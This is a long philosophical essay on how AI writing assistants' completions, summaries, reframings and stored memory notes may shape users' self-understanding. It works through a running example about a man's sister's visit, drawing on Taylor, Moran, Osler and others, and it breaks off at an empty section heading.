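# Epistemic autonomy and AI assistants that finish people's thoughts

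## What it means for an assistant to finish a thought

Epistemic autonomy means forming and revising one's beliefs, including beliefs about oneself, through one's own judgement. That can include relying on others. Someone who takes a doctor's word about a rash is using judgement well if they have good reason to trust the doctor. Many people now do part of their writing and thinking with AI assistants, programs that propose words, shorten or rewrite messages, and act on guesses about what the user wants. Much of what people type into these programs is about their own lives. Do the assistants change how people understand their lives, and if so, when is the change harmful?

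A man types into his phone, "I've been off since my sister's visit." This commits him to very little. "Off" could mean sad, irritable, tired or coming down with something. "Since" marks when it started but leaves open whether the visit caused it. He says nothing about how his sister behaved. Suppose he then adds that she stayed four days, they cooked together, he gave her the bed and slept badly on the sofa, and on the last evening she said his flat looked like a student's.

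### Four things an assistant can do with the message

In a completion, the assistant proposes the next words while the person is still writing. After "visit", the words "and I think I just need some space" appear in grey, and the man can accept them with one tap. He had reported only a state and a rough date, but the completed sentence adds a need that steers him away from his sister. The assistant also supplied the "I think", which makes the need sound like something he found by introspection, though he hasn't done any.

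Summarising what a person said or lived through means choosing what to keep. His message might be summarised as "Upset after sister criticised his flat." Each part is based on something he wrote, but "upset" has replaced "off", "criticised" is stronger than "remarked", and the sofa and the four bad nights are missing. The bad nights would explain feeling off about as well as the remark does, but anyone who reads only the summary, including the man himself a month later, won't see that explanation.

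Reframing rewrites a person's account to give it a different evaluation, usually a more hopeful one. An example is "My sister's visit stirred some things up, and I'm learning what I need from time with family," when the man had not mentioned learning anything. Therapists have long used reframing against harsh self-judgements. *Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case, in which a person who calls himself a complete failure over a missed deadline gets back a sentence about a setback and a chance to learn. The man with the sister had not judged himself, so the reframing has nothing to soften and only adds a moral.

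The last operation is inference about the user, in which the assistant concludes what a person feels, wants or is like, and states it or acts on it. Here it concludes that he feels hurt and wants to talk it through, and drafts a text to his sister: "Loved having you here. What you said about the flat stung a bit. Can we talk this week?" The draft adds an emotion, its cause and an intention. If he sends it, his sister will answer, perhaps with an apology, and the two of them will then have a hurt to deal with, whether or not he felt hurt before.

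A single reply can do several of these at once, and any of the additions might be true. Perhaps the remark did sting and he was slow to notice. An assistant that guesses right may have helped him, which is partly why the subject is hard.

### How the systems produce their suggestions

All four operations usually rely on a language model, a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each fragment (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software picks a probable fragment, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its fragments, each calculated given everything before it. Engineers set these probabilities by training the model on an enormous quantity of writing, and they usually train assistants further towards answers that people rate highly. So "I just need some space" may come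 up because a great many people have written something like it after openings like his, which bears on this man only so far as he resembles them. Personal data can make the suggestions fit him better. According to Apple's *How to use Auto-Correction and predictive text on your iPhone*, the keyboard's suggestions draw on the user's past conversations, writing style and the websites he visits in Safari.

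The output also depends on instructions that the user may never see. Yang and colleagues built a tool that sent each participant's account of a stressful experience to GPT-4o through a chain of prompts, with worked examples at each step. The model had to identify the core thoughts, emotions and "cognitive distortions" (habitual errors such as treating one failure as total), challenge the unhelpful patterns, then write a more balanced version, and finally acknowledge the person's feelings and connect actions to values. The participant saw only the finished rewrite. An instruction to identify distortions can lead the model to find one even when the text contains none, as may well be the case with "I've been off since my sister's visit."

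The first version of ChatGPT's memory, in 2024, mostly stored a fact when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the newer method, in which a background process goes through many past chats and writes a running account of the user without being asked. In OpenAI's example, it notes that the user is going to Singapore in July and later updates the note to say that the user went. The user can easily check that, but if he had complained about his sister twice in the spring, the account might also say that he "has a tense relationship with his sister". That is an interpretation, and the assistant's next draft would start from it. Users can correct or dismiss entries on a summary page, which protects those who check the page and already have their own view to correct it with.

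None of this requires specialist software. The iPhone keyboard offers completions, and so does Smart Compose in Gmail, where pressing Tab inserts the suggested wording, as Google's *6 Gmail AI features to help save you time* explains. Gmail also summarises long threads, a feature that Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail* lists for paying users worldwide and for free personal accounts in the United States. For rewriting, Apple used to provide buttons with labels such as "Friendly" and "Professional". 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 beta 2 includes Write with Siri* (2026) reported that Write with Siri had replaced them, so users now describe the change they want. A user who asked it to "make this less gloomy" would be using it as a reframing tool. Some mental health platforms also offer purpose-built reframing tools, and Yang and colleagues report that these platforms reach hundreds of thousands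 of people.

Assistants now also routinely draft messages based on what they infer about the user. Apple (2026) announced in June that its rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, could reflect how a user usually writes to each recipient, down to the punctuation, so a man's text to his sister would read like his other texts to her. *Siri AI is Now Available Across iOS 27, iPadOS 27* (Qureshi, 2026) reported that the assistant reached the public in September as a beta in English. Apple added languages in October. Google has taken a similar approach in Gmail, where, according to an executive quoted by Fortune (2026), the AI takes in a user's style, greetings and sign-offs, "and also what's going on in your life", to suggest a reply.

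### Facts about oneself, and what one makes of them

Such a draft might change what a person believes about himself. The philosopher Osler (2025), in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, distinguishes self-knowledge, self-understanding and self-narrative. Self-knowledge consists of true and well-founded factual beliefs about oneself, such as what one feels or how one slept. The man knows, for example, that he slept badly on the sofa. Self-understanding is how he interprets such facts, including why he acted or felt as he did. For example, he might attribute his mood to the sofa or to the remark. Self-narrative is the longer story about who he is and is becoming, such as that he is the one in the family who never quite grew up.

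As Osler points out, the three depend on each other. A story needs facts and interpretations to build on, and it also affects which facts a person attends to. A man who already sees himself as the family disappointment will remember the remark about the flat and forget the cooking. The distinction still matters for deciding what could count as a mistake. A sleep tracker could help establish how he slept, but not whether the bad nights or the remark left him feeling off, and he may have no clear answer himself, even on reflection. Self-authorship here means having the leading part in settling questions of this second kind, about what one's experiences mean and what one values.

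### Four effects that are easy to confuse

If the man accepts the completion and sends the message, the assistant has at least changed his wording. Fortune reported an internal Google figure that 70% of business users of Help me write, the company's drafting tool, took its suggestion, but this measures only whether they accepted the wording. People accept phrases they only half mean because the phrases are convenient and good enough, so the man might still blame the sofa if someone asked him the next day.

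A second possibility is a change of opinion, meaning a change in what he believes about something beyond his own case. He might come away thinking that adult siblings should keep visits short, without explaining his own week any differently. Or he might form no new views about siblings but come to believe that his sister hurt him, and say so when a friend asks how the visit went. That would be a change in self-understanding, and if it lasts and spreads to other memories of her, it may become a change in self-narrative.

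He has lost an ability if, the next time he feels off and has no assistant, he is worse at working out why than he used to be. Handing the job over once does not show this. People use shopping lists without losing the ability to remember, and a person can stop doing something for years and still be able to do it. To show a loss, we would have to compare how he manages without the assistant with how he managed before, or with how similar people manage who never had one.

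Evidence for one of these effects is weak evidence for the next. A study that finds AI phrasing in people's diaries shows that their wording changed. To find out whether their self-understanding changed too, researchers have to ask the diarists later, away from the text, what they think happened. Asking whether the text feels like theirs won't settle it, because people can have that feeling, which psychologists call psychological ownership, about words a machine wrote and lack it about a sentence that describes them exactly.

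### Why influence is not yet harm

A change in self-understanding can start with a machine's suggestion without being a loss of autonomy. If being supplied with words were a harm, learning to talk would be harmful too. The man learned to call a mood "off" from other people, along with nearly everything else he has for describing his inner life. A friend who hears the story and says "you sound hurt" has made the same inference as the assistant. Therapists routinely help people see their experiences differently, and a reader may find in a novel the first good description of a jealousy she has had for years.

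Other people also correct us, which is hard to do by reflecting alone. Osler says her sister would back up a story that cast Osler as the bossy older sister, but would doubt one that cast her as the quiet one. People's influence can also be harmful. Osler's examples include relatives who bring up childhood mistakes until a grown person cannot see past them, and partners who quietly discourage any story of independence. So we can't tell whether an influence is helpful or harmful just from whether it comes from a person or a machine.

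An assistant's additions still differ from a friend's, in ways that depend on the operation. The friend who says "you sound hurt" says it in her own voice, and he can ask her why she thinks so, or reflect that she has never liked his sister. A completion appears inside his own sentence, in the first person, with no speaker to question, and a reframing usually does too. When the assistant drafts a text, it may never state its inference as a claim; he sees a friendly message written on the assumption that he feels hurt. An addition is probably harder to weigh when it is harder to see, though experiments would be needed to show how much harder. Philosophers disagree about what would make an interpretation his own once he has weighed it.

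### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Research on this is scattered. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026) reviewed 102 papers on AI and the self, published between 2013 and mid-2025 in the main outlets of human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers). It describes findings split between subfields that start from different theories of what a self is. The methods differ as much as the theories.

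Researchers can use philosophical argument to work out what would count as a harm and whether a described case is one, but not how common such cases are. The best tool for studying cause and effect is the controlled experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people to write with or without suggestions, so that a difference between the groups probably comes from the suggestions. These experiments are usually artificial. The researchers often pick the topic, the exposure may last minutes, and they can't randomly assign life events such as a visit from a difficult sister. Studies of cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task, are the natural place to look for lost ability, provided they test people after taking the tool away. They work best on tasks with a right answer, which a question like "why have I been off?" doesn't come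 with.

Interviews and journaling studies cover real events and how people interpret them, but people cannot report an influence they did not notice. These studies are also often small and short. Yang and colleagues worked with 28 people, 27 of them graduate students, in single sessions of about an hour. Every participant read an AI rewrite, so there was no comparison group. A study like that can record how people feel when they read a kinder version of their own story, but not whether they tell the story differently months later.

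People who rely on word completion to speak, because of a disability, can have years of experience with it in situations that matter to them. But for many of them the alternative to a suggested word is a long delay or silence, so they face a different choice from the man with the phone. Records of real conversations with assistants are unstaged and available in large numbers. His record would contain the message, the draft to his sister and perhaps his edits, but it would not show whether he had felt hurt before he read the draft.

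## What philosophers say makes a self-interpretation one's own

When the man writes that he has been "off" since his sister's visit, he may be reporting a mood that was there before he looked for a word, as he would report a rash. Or the word may partly make the mood what it is. In the first case, an assistant that proposes "hurt" can only be right or wrong about him, but in the second, the proposal could also change what he feels, which makes it harder to say whether it was right.

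### Reporting a feeling and making one

In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (Taylor, 1971), the philosopher Charles Taylor argues that emotion words do more than mark distinctions among feelings we would have had anyway, because people who learn subtler words for emotions often come to have subtler emotions. A reader who meets an unfamiliar emotion in a novel may afterwards notice it in herself or begin to feel it, and Taylor sees no clear line between the two. But he also denies that we feel something just because we think we do. We can't make ourselves accept just any description, and when we gladly accept one, other people may fairly tell us that we are deceiving ourselves.

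His explanation is that an emotion already contains a reading of the situation. In his example, shame involves a situation the person finds humiliating and an urge to hide, and nobody could explain that kind of hiding, which differs from hiding from a gunman, without mentioning shame. Such words also get their meaning from related words, as "respectful" does from "cringing" and "ironical". The same is true of the man's words. "Hurt" implies that his sister did something to him, whereas "crowded" implies only that a small flat held two people for four days. Choosing "hurt" therefore rules something out, which he may not notice if it is the only word on the screen.

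Taylor calls such creatures "self-interpreting animals". In his essay *Self-interpreting animals*, he places the idea in a tradition that includes Dilthey, Heidegger and Gadamer, and he went on to defend a more general version. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his later book *The Language Animal* sides with thinkers who hold that language makes new purposes and meanings possible. Dreon and Foolen, who draw on American pragmatism, have recently developed a similar view of human emotions as "enlanguaged".

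Taylor calls the work of finding such words articulation. Carrigan (2024), in *Seeing my response under the new description allows me to experience it*, quotes a late example from Taylor's *Cosmic Connections*. A man is angry at what another person did and takes his anger for moral indignation, until he sees that he was really disturbed by how bad it made his own inaction look. This realization rearranges his feelings, or brings them into conflict where there was none before. Taylor allows that the man may already have had an inkling of this, which would give the new description something to match. An assistant that suggests the word "hurt" could have the same effect on a man who half knows that he is hurt. If he has no such inkling, nothing in Taylor's account makes the word true just because he accepts it.

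In *What language does to feelings*, Colombetti (2009) argues that words can simply report a feeling, but can also help to constitute it, clarify it, enhance it, or bring on an experience that surprises the speaker. If the man is tired and writes that he is, that's a report. Changing "off" to "crowded" may clarify a muddle. Writing "she always does this" will probably strengthen any annoyance he has, and reading "what you said about the flat stung a bit" in a draft could give him a twinge he hadn't had. Afterwards, an observer would find the same thing in each case, a feeling and a sentence that matches it.

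Colombetti also says that a label makes a complicated feeling visible and accessible, and that the labels in circulation influence what people feel, as well as the reverse. The emotion researcher Hoemann told KU News, in *Researcher examines the ties between language and emotion*, that having a word for a feeling makes it "a kind of common currency", though people can recognise a feeling without a word for it when somebody describes the situation. A language model favours probable words, so it mostly uses common names for feelings. If a person's feeling has no ready name, the model may therefore use the common name of the most similar feeling.

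Philosophers who think of introspection as a kind of inner perception would resist much of this. They hold that the feeling exists first and introspection detects it, which explains why self-examination takes effort and can go wrong. On this view, an assistant only provides a second way to detect the feeling, which may be more or less accurate than introspection. David Armstrong, who defended a view of this kind, allowed that one person might in principle have introspective access to another's mind, as Richard Moran points out in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001).

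### When believing a description changes the feeling

Moran agrees with these philosophers that there are facts about a person's mind, and that the person can get them wrong. He also thinks Taylor has noticed something the comparison with perception leaves out, and tries to work out when redescribing a feeling changes it.

A new description changes a feeling only if the person believes it. Someone can describe a Vermeer as a Rembrandt without changing her mind about who painted it, and people can describe their own moods the same way. Belief matters because emotions are attitudes towards things, and depend on what the person thinks about those things. Someone who decides that a fear is unfounded will normally stop being afraid, although phobias are an exception. Beliefs about a toothache have much less effect on the toothache. So tapping "I just need some space" won't change the man's feelings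 until he starts to believe it.

In a few cases, believing something about one's own life is enough to make it at least partly true. Someone who believes he is ambivalent about his work thereby has some doubt about it, and a marriage that one partner regards as a failure is, to that extent, failing. But believing that one is wholehearted doesn't make it true, because wholeheartedness excludes even unnoticed doubts. Moran writes that, as far as this mechanism goes, "the only possible direction is downwards". If he is right, an assistant's inference that the man has mixed feelings about his sister could become partly true once he believes it, but a reframing in which he is at peace with the visit could not. Moran adds that the ambivalence may go no deeper than a passing thought.

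More often, a mistaken self-description remains false but still changes how the person feels and acts. Moran imagines two people who both feel grateful to a benefactor. One of them, a cynic, thinks his gratitude is bound up with resentment. He may be wrong, but he will feel and act differently from the other, and no one could describe him properly without mentioning how he sees his gratitude. In the same way, the man might wrongly conclude that he resents his sister and become colder to her on the phone. If someone then asked him whether the assistant had understood him, he would say yes, but his agreement would be poor evidence that it had guessed right.

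### Avowing an attitude and attributing it to oneself

Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, calls "What is it that I feel about him?" a theoretical question, because a discovery about an existing state would answer it. "What do I think about the chances of getting there on time?" is usually a deliberative question, which the person answers by making up her mind. Someone who says "I don't know how I feel about that" could be facing either question. She may have a feeling she can't identify, or she may not have settled what to feel.

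A person answers a deliberative question about her own belief by considering the reasons that bear on its truth. Moran calls this "transparency". In an example he takes from Gareth Evans, someone asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war thinks about the world instead of searching her mind for a belief. Her answer is an avowal. She needs no evidence about herself to give it, and in giving it she commits herself to a claim about the world. An attribution rests on evidence about the person, which might include her dreams and passing thoughts as well as her behaviour, and she can accept it while committing herself only to a fact about her own psychology.

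Moran describes a therapy patient who has learned, from her analyst's interpretations and from evidence she accepts, that she feels betrayed by another child. When she asks herself whether that child did betray her, she concludes that the child didn't, or she can't decide. She can report the feeling but can't avow it. The philosopher Georges Rey's "educated neurotic" is in a similar position, since he knows enough psychology to ascribe a repressed attitude to himself correctly but still can't avow it. Moran also imagines an extreme case, a person who knows all her own attitudes at once and without error, by a sort of telepathy directed at herself. In his view she still lacks ordinary self-knowledge, because she doesn't know what she believes by judging what is true, or what she resents by judging what deserves resentment.

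Now suppose the assistant tells the man, "You seem resentful of your sister." It has some evidence for this in his choice of words and where he put the remark about the flat. If he answers "I suppose I am" because the assistant's wording is confident, he has accepted an attribution, and even if it is true, he knows of his resentment only as a neighbour might.

To avow resentment, he would have to consider whether his sister wronged him. He gave her the bed, so he can hardly blame her for the sofa. Her remark about the flat may have been rude, or it may have been a joke, since the flat does look like a student's. If he decides there is nothing to resent, the resentment may fade. It may also persist despite his judgment, in which case he has learned something more about himself. If he decides that she was unkind and that he minds, the resentment is his in Moran's sense, no matter who mentioned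 it first.

An attribution can therefore become an avowal, and this takes the same reflection whether "you seem resentful" comes from a friend or a machine. The difference between the two is easy to miss when an AI completes the sentence, because "I resent how she spoke to me" has the grammar of an avowal even if the man has not thought about how she spoke to him.

Moran's distinction doesn't cover everything the man might want to know. Being off is hardly an attitude towards anything, and he can't find out whether four bad nights caused it by asking whether it is justified. What caused it is a theoretical question even for him, and an observant friend may answer it better than he does. Most feelings don't come from deliberation either. Moran grants this and requires only that someone who is afraid, for example, can see the point of asking whether there is anything to fear.

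### Can people read themselves any better?

Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, would trust the man's observations of himself much less than the discussion so far has. He argues that people make gross mistakes about their own current experience, even when they reflect on it at length in favourable conditions. For example, people are unsure whether emotion is an entirely bodily experience, and whether all instances of joy share some feeling. He also describes his wife telling him that he seems angry about doing the dishes. He sincerely looks for the anger and can't find it, but concludes that she reads his face better than he introspects.

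Peter Carruthers goes further in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). On his theory, people have no direct access to their own judgements and decisions. They work out what they think by interpreting their inner speech, bodily feelings and behaviour with the same faculty they use to read other people. This happens so fast that the result feels like direct knowledge. Carruthers supports the theory with cases in which people sincerely make up reasons for what they do. In one, experimenters flashed the word "walk" to the right hemisphere of a patient whose hemispheres had been surgically separated. He got up to leave. When they asked him why, he had to answer with his left hemisphere, which had not received the word, and he said he was going to fetch a Coke.

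If these philosophers are right, the man may be guessing about his feelings too, so the complaint that "it was only a machine's guess" is weaker than it sounds. But Schwitzgebel's wife could see her husband's face and had known him for years, while the assistant has only a few sentences the man wrote and whatever the company has stored. Carruthers's theory also gives the man a reason for caution. If he interprets himself partly from his inner speech and behaviour, then a first-person sentence he has just read, or a message he has just sent, is more evidence for that interpretation, and he may be unable to feel that it came from outside.

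Scepticism about introspection has limits as well. *Introspective Insecurity*, a response to Schwitzgebel whose author is drawn to both optimism and pessimism, notes that even Schwitzgebel's doubts mostly spare the most mundane features of consciousness. The man probably knows that he slept badly. Even if he were wrong about his moods half the time, he would still be the one who has to decide whether his sister's remark deserved an emotional response. Moran's claim about avowal concerns that decision, so it would still stand.

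### Tests of autonomy

Philosophers have tried to say which of a person's attitudes count as their own, given that outside influences shape them all. Most wrote about desires and values, so their tests have to be extended somewhat to cover a belief about why one feels off.

Harry Frankfurt's essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) contrasts two drug addicts. Both crave the drug, but one wants the craving not to move him and the other is content that it does. Frankfurt thinks a person makes a desire more fully his own, however it arose, by wanting it to be the one that leads him to act. He calls this kind of wish a second-order volition, and he calls a creature that has none a wanton.

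A familiar difficulty is that taking sides has causes too. An assistant might suggest that the man is hurt and then, when he wonders whether that's reasonable, reassure him that his hurt is valid. It would then have influenced both the feeling and his approval of it. Gerald Dworkin responded to this problem by also requiring procedural independence, which means that nobody has subverted the person's reflection by hypnosis, manipulation or similar means. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) he shifted the emphasis from single desires to the capacity to reflect critically on them and to accept or change them. A person can have this capacity without always using it, as when he sends a text without thinking.

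John Christman made the history of the attitude part of the test. In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), he asks whether the person would have resisted the way a desire developed if they had paid attention to it, and he requires that they be able to reflect on this without self-deception. In his later version, in *The Politics of Persons* (2009), the criterion is alienation. A person lacks autonomy with respect to an attitude if, on reflecting about how they came to have it, they would repudiate it and feel it as a constraint. They needn't actually reflect on it.

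*Relational Autonomy* (2000), a collection of essays edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, covers several views that share the conviction that people acquire and keep the abilities for self-government through social relationships, and that bad relationships can stunt those abilities. Some relational theorists would add a condition about relationships to a test like Christman's. Others, including Stoljar, argue that a preference can fail to be autonomous because an oppressive norm lies behind it, even if the person reflects and approves. Several relational theorists also stress self-trust. If the man's family has treated him for years as the one who never quite grew up, he may distrust his own reading of the visit and find the assistant's more convincing merely because it isn't his.

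In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz describes the autonomous person as part author of his own life, "part" because other people and circumstances always contribute. Autonomy requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz was thinking of jobs and relationships more than of moods, and he judged autonomy over a whole life. Self-authorship applies his idea to self-interpretation and requires the person to be the main author.

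A separate debate concerns deference. Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that everyone must trust their own faculties, and so must extend some trust to other people, who have similar faculties. When a person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what someone else believes than by working it out herself, Zagzebski thinks she should let the other person's belief replace her own reasons, and that she still governs herself in doing so. In *Epistemic Autonomy* (2022), a volume he edited with Kirk Lougheed, Jonathan Matheson treats epistemic autonomy as a virtue, a disposition to judge well when to think for oneself and when to rely on others. Defenders of thinking for oneself often reply to arguments like Zagzebski's that it is much easier to get a true belief from someone else than to get an understanding of why it is true.

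Both sides have a point about the man. He could sensibly defer on whether bad sleep lowers people's moods. But if he defers on whether his sister's remark was unkind, then, like Moran's patient, he gets a verdict without the reasons he would need to defend it or give it up. The risk grows when someone defers to a chatbot about whole episodes of his life, which Osler discusses as narrative deference.

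### Verdicts on the sister's visit

Three versions of the story all end with the man believing that his sister hurt him. In the first, he sends the draft because it's convenient, she apologises, and within a week he is telling friends that she hurt him. In the second, he stops at the word "stung", goes back over the last evening, and decides that the remark was a put-down and that he minded it. The third is like the second, except that the draft mentions hurt because the assistant has stored a note, which he doesn't know exists, about a "tense relationship with his sister".

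| Is the belief his own? | He drifts into it | He weighs it | He weighs it, unaware of the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avowal | No, he picked it up from the messages | Yes | Yes |
| Endorsement (Frankfurt) | No, he has taken no stand | Yes | Yes |
| Capacity to reflect (Dworkin) | He keeps the capacity but didn't use it | Yes | Yes, unless the note subverted his reflection |
| History (Christman) | Yes, if he wouldn't disown it on learning how it arose | Yes | Depends how he would react to the note |
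| Relational views | Doubtful if he has learned to distrust himself | The same doubt remains | The same doubt, and he can't dispute a note he can't see |
| Part authorship (Raz) | A small matter unless it becomes a habit | Yes | Yes, unless someone used the note to steer him |
| Justified deference (Zagzebski) | No, he never judged the assistant a better guide | Yes, and he hardly defers | Yes, if the belief would survive his learning of the note |

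When he weighs the suggestion, nearly every test gives him the belief, and even the relational doubt is about his family.

The tests differ more about drifting. Christman's test is lenient, since an easygoing man who wouldn't mind learning where his belief came from passes it without ever having thought about his sister. That may be acceptable for a taste in music. But a belief that his sister hurt him also has consequences for her, so Moran's requirement that he consider what she did seems better.

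In the third version, Frankfurt's test gives the same answer as in the second, yet most people would want to know about the note. Even though the man judged the remark on its merits, the note could have affected what evidence he had in front of him. A draft that starts from the premise that the relationship is tense will probably mention the remark and leave out the evenings when they cooked together, so he weighs a selection without knowing it. If he learned this, he would have a reason to go over the evidence again, whether or not he felt alienated from his conclusion.

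### When the assistant's words are better

Suppose the assistant offers a sentence he wouldn't have thought of himself: "I think I ended up feeling like the guest." He had given up his bed, slept badly in his own living room and listened to a remark about his flat. He had been treating the sofa and the remark as competing explanations, and the sentence combines them. He is relieved to read it and thinks it is right.

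This looks like articulation as Taylor describes it. The man passes Frankfurt's test because he endorses the sentence wholeheartedly, and he would probably pass Christman's too, since he would happily tell anyone where he got it. It would be odd to insist that he use a worse phrase of his own, since we don't ask that of someone who found the words for her jealousy in a novel.

His gladness is still weak evidence, because Taylor's warning about definitions that we gladly take up applies here. *Epistemic Autonomy & LLM-Enhanced Deliberation* (2026), a paper for a conference in July, describes the danger that a person talking with any capable partner may adopt the partner's formulation too early, believing that it truly expresses what he wanted to say. A well-turned sentence easily gives people the pleasure of feeling that they have understood something. Osler takes from the philosopher C. Thi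 Nguyen the point that this pleasure encourages people to stop inquiring, whether or not they have understood.

The man can find out more by testing the sentence against details it wasn't written to fit. If he felt like a guest, he may also have minded when his sister took over the kitchen. If he remembers enjoying it, the sentence is too neat. He could compare it with a duller explanation, such as that he was tired and she was tactless. He could also revise it, and in doing so he might learn that "guest" is wrong and that what bothered him was being the younger brother again.

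The conference paper counts this kind of mutual adjustment between a formulation and the person's other convictions among the abilities that epistemic autonomy depends on, along with disambiguating, differentiating and articulating. An assistant could help him practise these abilities, for instance by offering several readings and asking what counts against each. It could also weaken them if it regularly does the conceptual work for him.

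If the sentence passes this test, there is no good reason to deny that it is his. He can say what in the visit makes it true, and he would drop it if he learned that he had misremembered. It can be his even if he lacked the ability to find the words alone, because people own many thoughts that they couldn't have been the first to phrase. Raz's longer view raises a different worry, which a test of one belief at a time would miss. Even if every one of these sentences passed, after ten years in which all the good ones came from the assistant, it would be hard to say that the man had taken the leading part in working out what his life meant.

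## Philosophical arguments about AI as co-author of a person's story

People rarely put together their life story alone. Parents tell children what happened in their earliest years, and long-married couples tell each other's stories until they are no longer sure which stories are whose. Philosophers have recently asked what can go wrong when other people help shape a person's story. They have mostly considered families and partners, but some have also considered machines.

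### Letting someone else tell it

Eleanor Byrne (2024), in *Narrative deference*, describes the most one-sided arrangement. A person narratively defers when she gives someone else more authority than herself over an experience that matters to who she takes herself to be. Asking an old classmate which year they graduated doesn't count, because the answer matters little to her sense of who she is. One of Byrne's cases is a woman with functional seizures, which look like epileptic ones but have a different cause. She relies on her partner both to notice that a seizure is coming and to interpret what she felt before, during and after it. The partner's interpretation then shapes what she tells her psychiatrist.

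Byrne starts from the fact that illness, trauma or infancy can leave people unable to narrate important experiences themselves. Someone else may be better placed to do it, and a story that makes sense of frightening feelings can give a person some control over them. But deferring takes very little trust. A woman may defer to her partner's account while resenting the partner and doubting the partner's judgement in general, as long as she trusts it more than her own on this subject. Relying on the partner may also make her less confident in her own version, which gives her more reason to defer next time. Deference can therefore help people, but it also exposes their basic sense of self to someone else's mistakes.

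Osler thinks people may come to defer to chatbots too. A chatbot can't fill in what someone has forgotten about an event, because it wasn't there. But it replies like another person, and people also assume that it is as objective as an instrument and knows more about the world than they do. If they let it interpret their experiences, they may take on prejudices from its training data. They would be quicker to suspect such prejudices in a relative.

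One might reply that a chatbot has no standing to tell the story. On an account Byrne uses, people earn the right to tell someone else's story by having been there or by learning about it in detail. A chatbot also can't punish disagreement. Some of the people Byrne has in mind accept a version they doubt because they could lose a relationship by rejecting it, whereas the man with the sister can tell his assistant it is wrong without losing anything.

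That reply works well for last week's visit, but less well over a longer period. If he has complained to the assistant about his sister for three years, its stored notes may be the best record he has of how he felt in the first year. He would then depend on the assistant somewhat as the woman depends on her partner, although the notes contain only the software's summary of what he told it.

### Gaslighting and railroading

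In *Narrative gaslighting*, Regina Fabry (2024) argues that because people work out their stories in conversation, a malicious listener can sabotage the process. He can dispute what the speaker remembers, deny that she is competent to see how the events fit together, or challenge her grasp of a concept, for instance by telling her that she doesn't know what harassment is. Fabry discusses a woman who called the police after her boyfriend assaulted her. While she was trying to explain, he asked her with fake concern whether she was blanking out. If this goes on long enough, the victim stops trusting herself to say what happened to her.

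Fabry assumes that gaslighters act on purpose. If so, an assistant isn't gaslighting anyone unless someone is using it to do that. Other philosophers allow for unintentional gaslighting, and Osler suggests that there can be an "environmental" kind. For example, a phone might turn the photographs of an abusive relationship into a slideshow with sentimental music. Nobody photographed the bad evenings, so the slideshow leaves them out, and the phone's owner begins to doubt her memory of them.

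It is probably better to keep the word for people, since it names a wrong that somebody commits. The loss of confidence could still be real. Someone who used a tool for finding distortions, like that of Yang and colleagues, would have her reading of her life corrected every day she used it, whether or not it needed correcting. Disagreement alone does no such damage, and an assistant could help the man by asking whether the sister might have been joking.

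Osler introduced her own concept, railroading, in *Narrative Railroading* (2024). She draws on the philosopher Peter Goldie's idea that people make a story out of events by selecting some, connecting them, and colouring the result with feeling and judgement. Anything that narrows a person's options at these steps railroads them to some degree, whether or not anyone intends it or gains by it. For example, a family might often retell a daughter's tantrums and seldom her kindnesses. If they say her tantrums made her mother anxious, she comes across as a difficult child, whereas she might come across as a frightened one if they said the anxiety came first. If the story is also coloured with shame, she may grow up believing that she was the problem. She needn't doubt her memory, and unlike a victim of gaslighting, she may end up more confident of her story than before.

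Osler's main examples are step counters and social media feeds, but Goldie's steps fit a writing assistant well. A summary selects events, a reframing colours them, and a completion can connect them, for example by continuing "I've been off since my sister's visit" with "because she". Cadelo's (2026) *Algorithmic identity and the narrative constitution of the self* distinguishes the profiles that recommender systems build from the narratives people use to give meaning to events. A stored note such as "has a tense relationship with his sister" is more like a profile, since it has no beginning and gives no reasons, but an assistant can start a story from it.

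Osler concedes to her critics that everyone tells stories from inherited templates, so everyone is railroaded in a weak sense, and that some constraints help people tell a story at all. She also grants that a flattering and somewhat inaccurate story about one's fitness may be worth having.

Her own metaphor suggests a further reply. She contrasts games that push the player along a track with "sandbox" games, in which players go where they like. A photo app presents one slideshow, but a chatbot will produce five readings of the visit if the man asks for them, including one in which he behaved badly. His family probably wouldn't do that. But this freedom helps him only if he asks, and he is least likely to ask when the first reading satisfies him.

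### Why people stop at a good reading

Nguyen (2021) tries to explain that satisfaction in *The seductions of clarity*. People can't investigate everything fully, so they need some signal that they have thought enough about a matter for now. Nguyen supposes that the feeling of clarity is one such signal, just as confusion is a signal to keep thinking. Anything that gives people this feeling without understanding can therefore make them stop before they find its flaws. A system of ideas produces the feeling if it makes things easy to classify and explain. Once the man has the phrase "tense relationship", he can use it to explain the remark, his bad mood and a birthday card that came late, and each explanation will feel like an insight.

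Nguyen presents this as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. Some of the evidence he cites concerns the simpler matter of how easily people take in a statement. People are more likely to believe a statement if it is familiar or printed in a legible typeface. He doesn't think this is foolish, and he cites an analysis by Reber and Unkelbach on which ease is a useful guide to truth when people meet more true statements than false ones. He also doesn't think an environment has to be designed to do harm in order to be hostile, as a superb pastry shop is to someone trying to eat healthily.

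There are two reasons to trust the signal less when an assistant is interpreting someone's life. Language models write fluently about almost anything, so a well-written sentence is poor evidence of knowledge about the person. Mistakes are also hard to detect. As Nguyen points out, people with a bad theory of bridges find out when their bridges fall down, but there is no such test for beliefs about morality and value. The man could believe for decades that he resents his sister without anything happening to correct him.

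Some inquiries ought to end. If a man has gone over a remark about his flat every night for a month, a clear and roughly correct interpretation that lets him sleep may do him more good than yet another one. To say that an assistant made him stop too early, we would need a view of how much thought the remark deserved, and Nguyen's argument doesn't include one.

### When the right concept is missing

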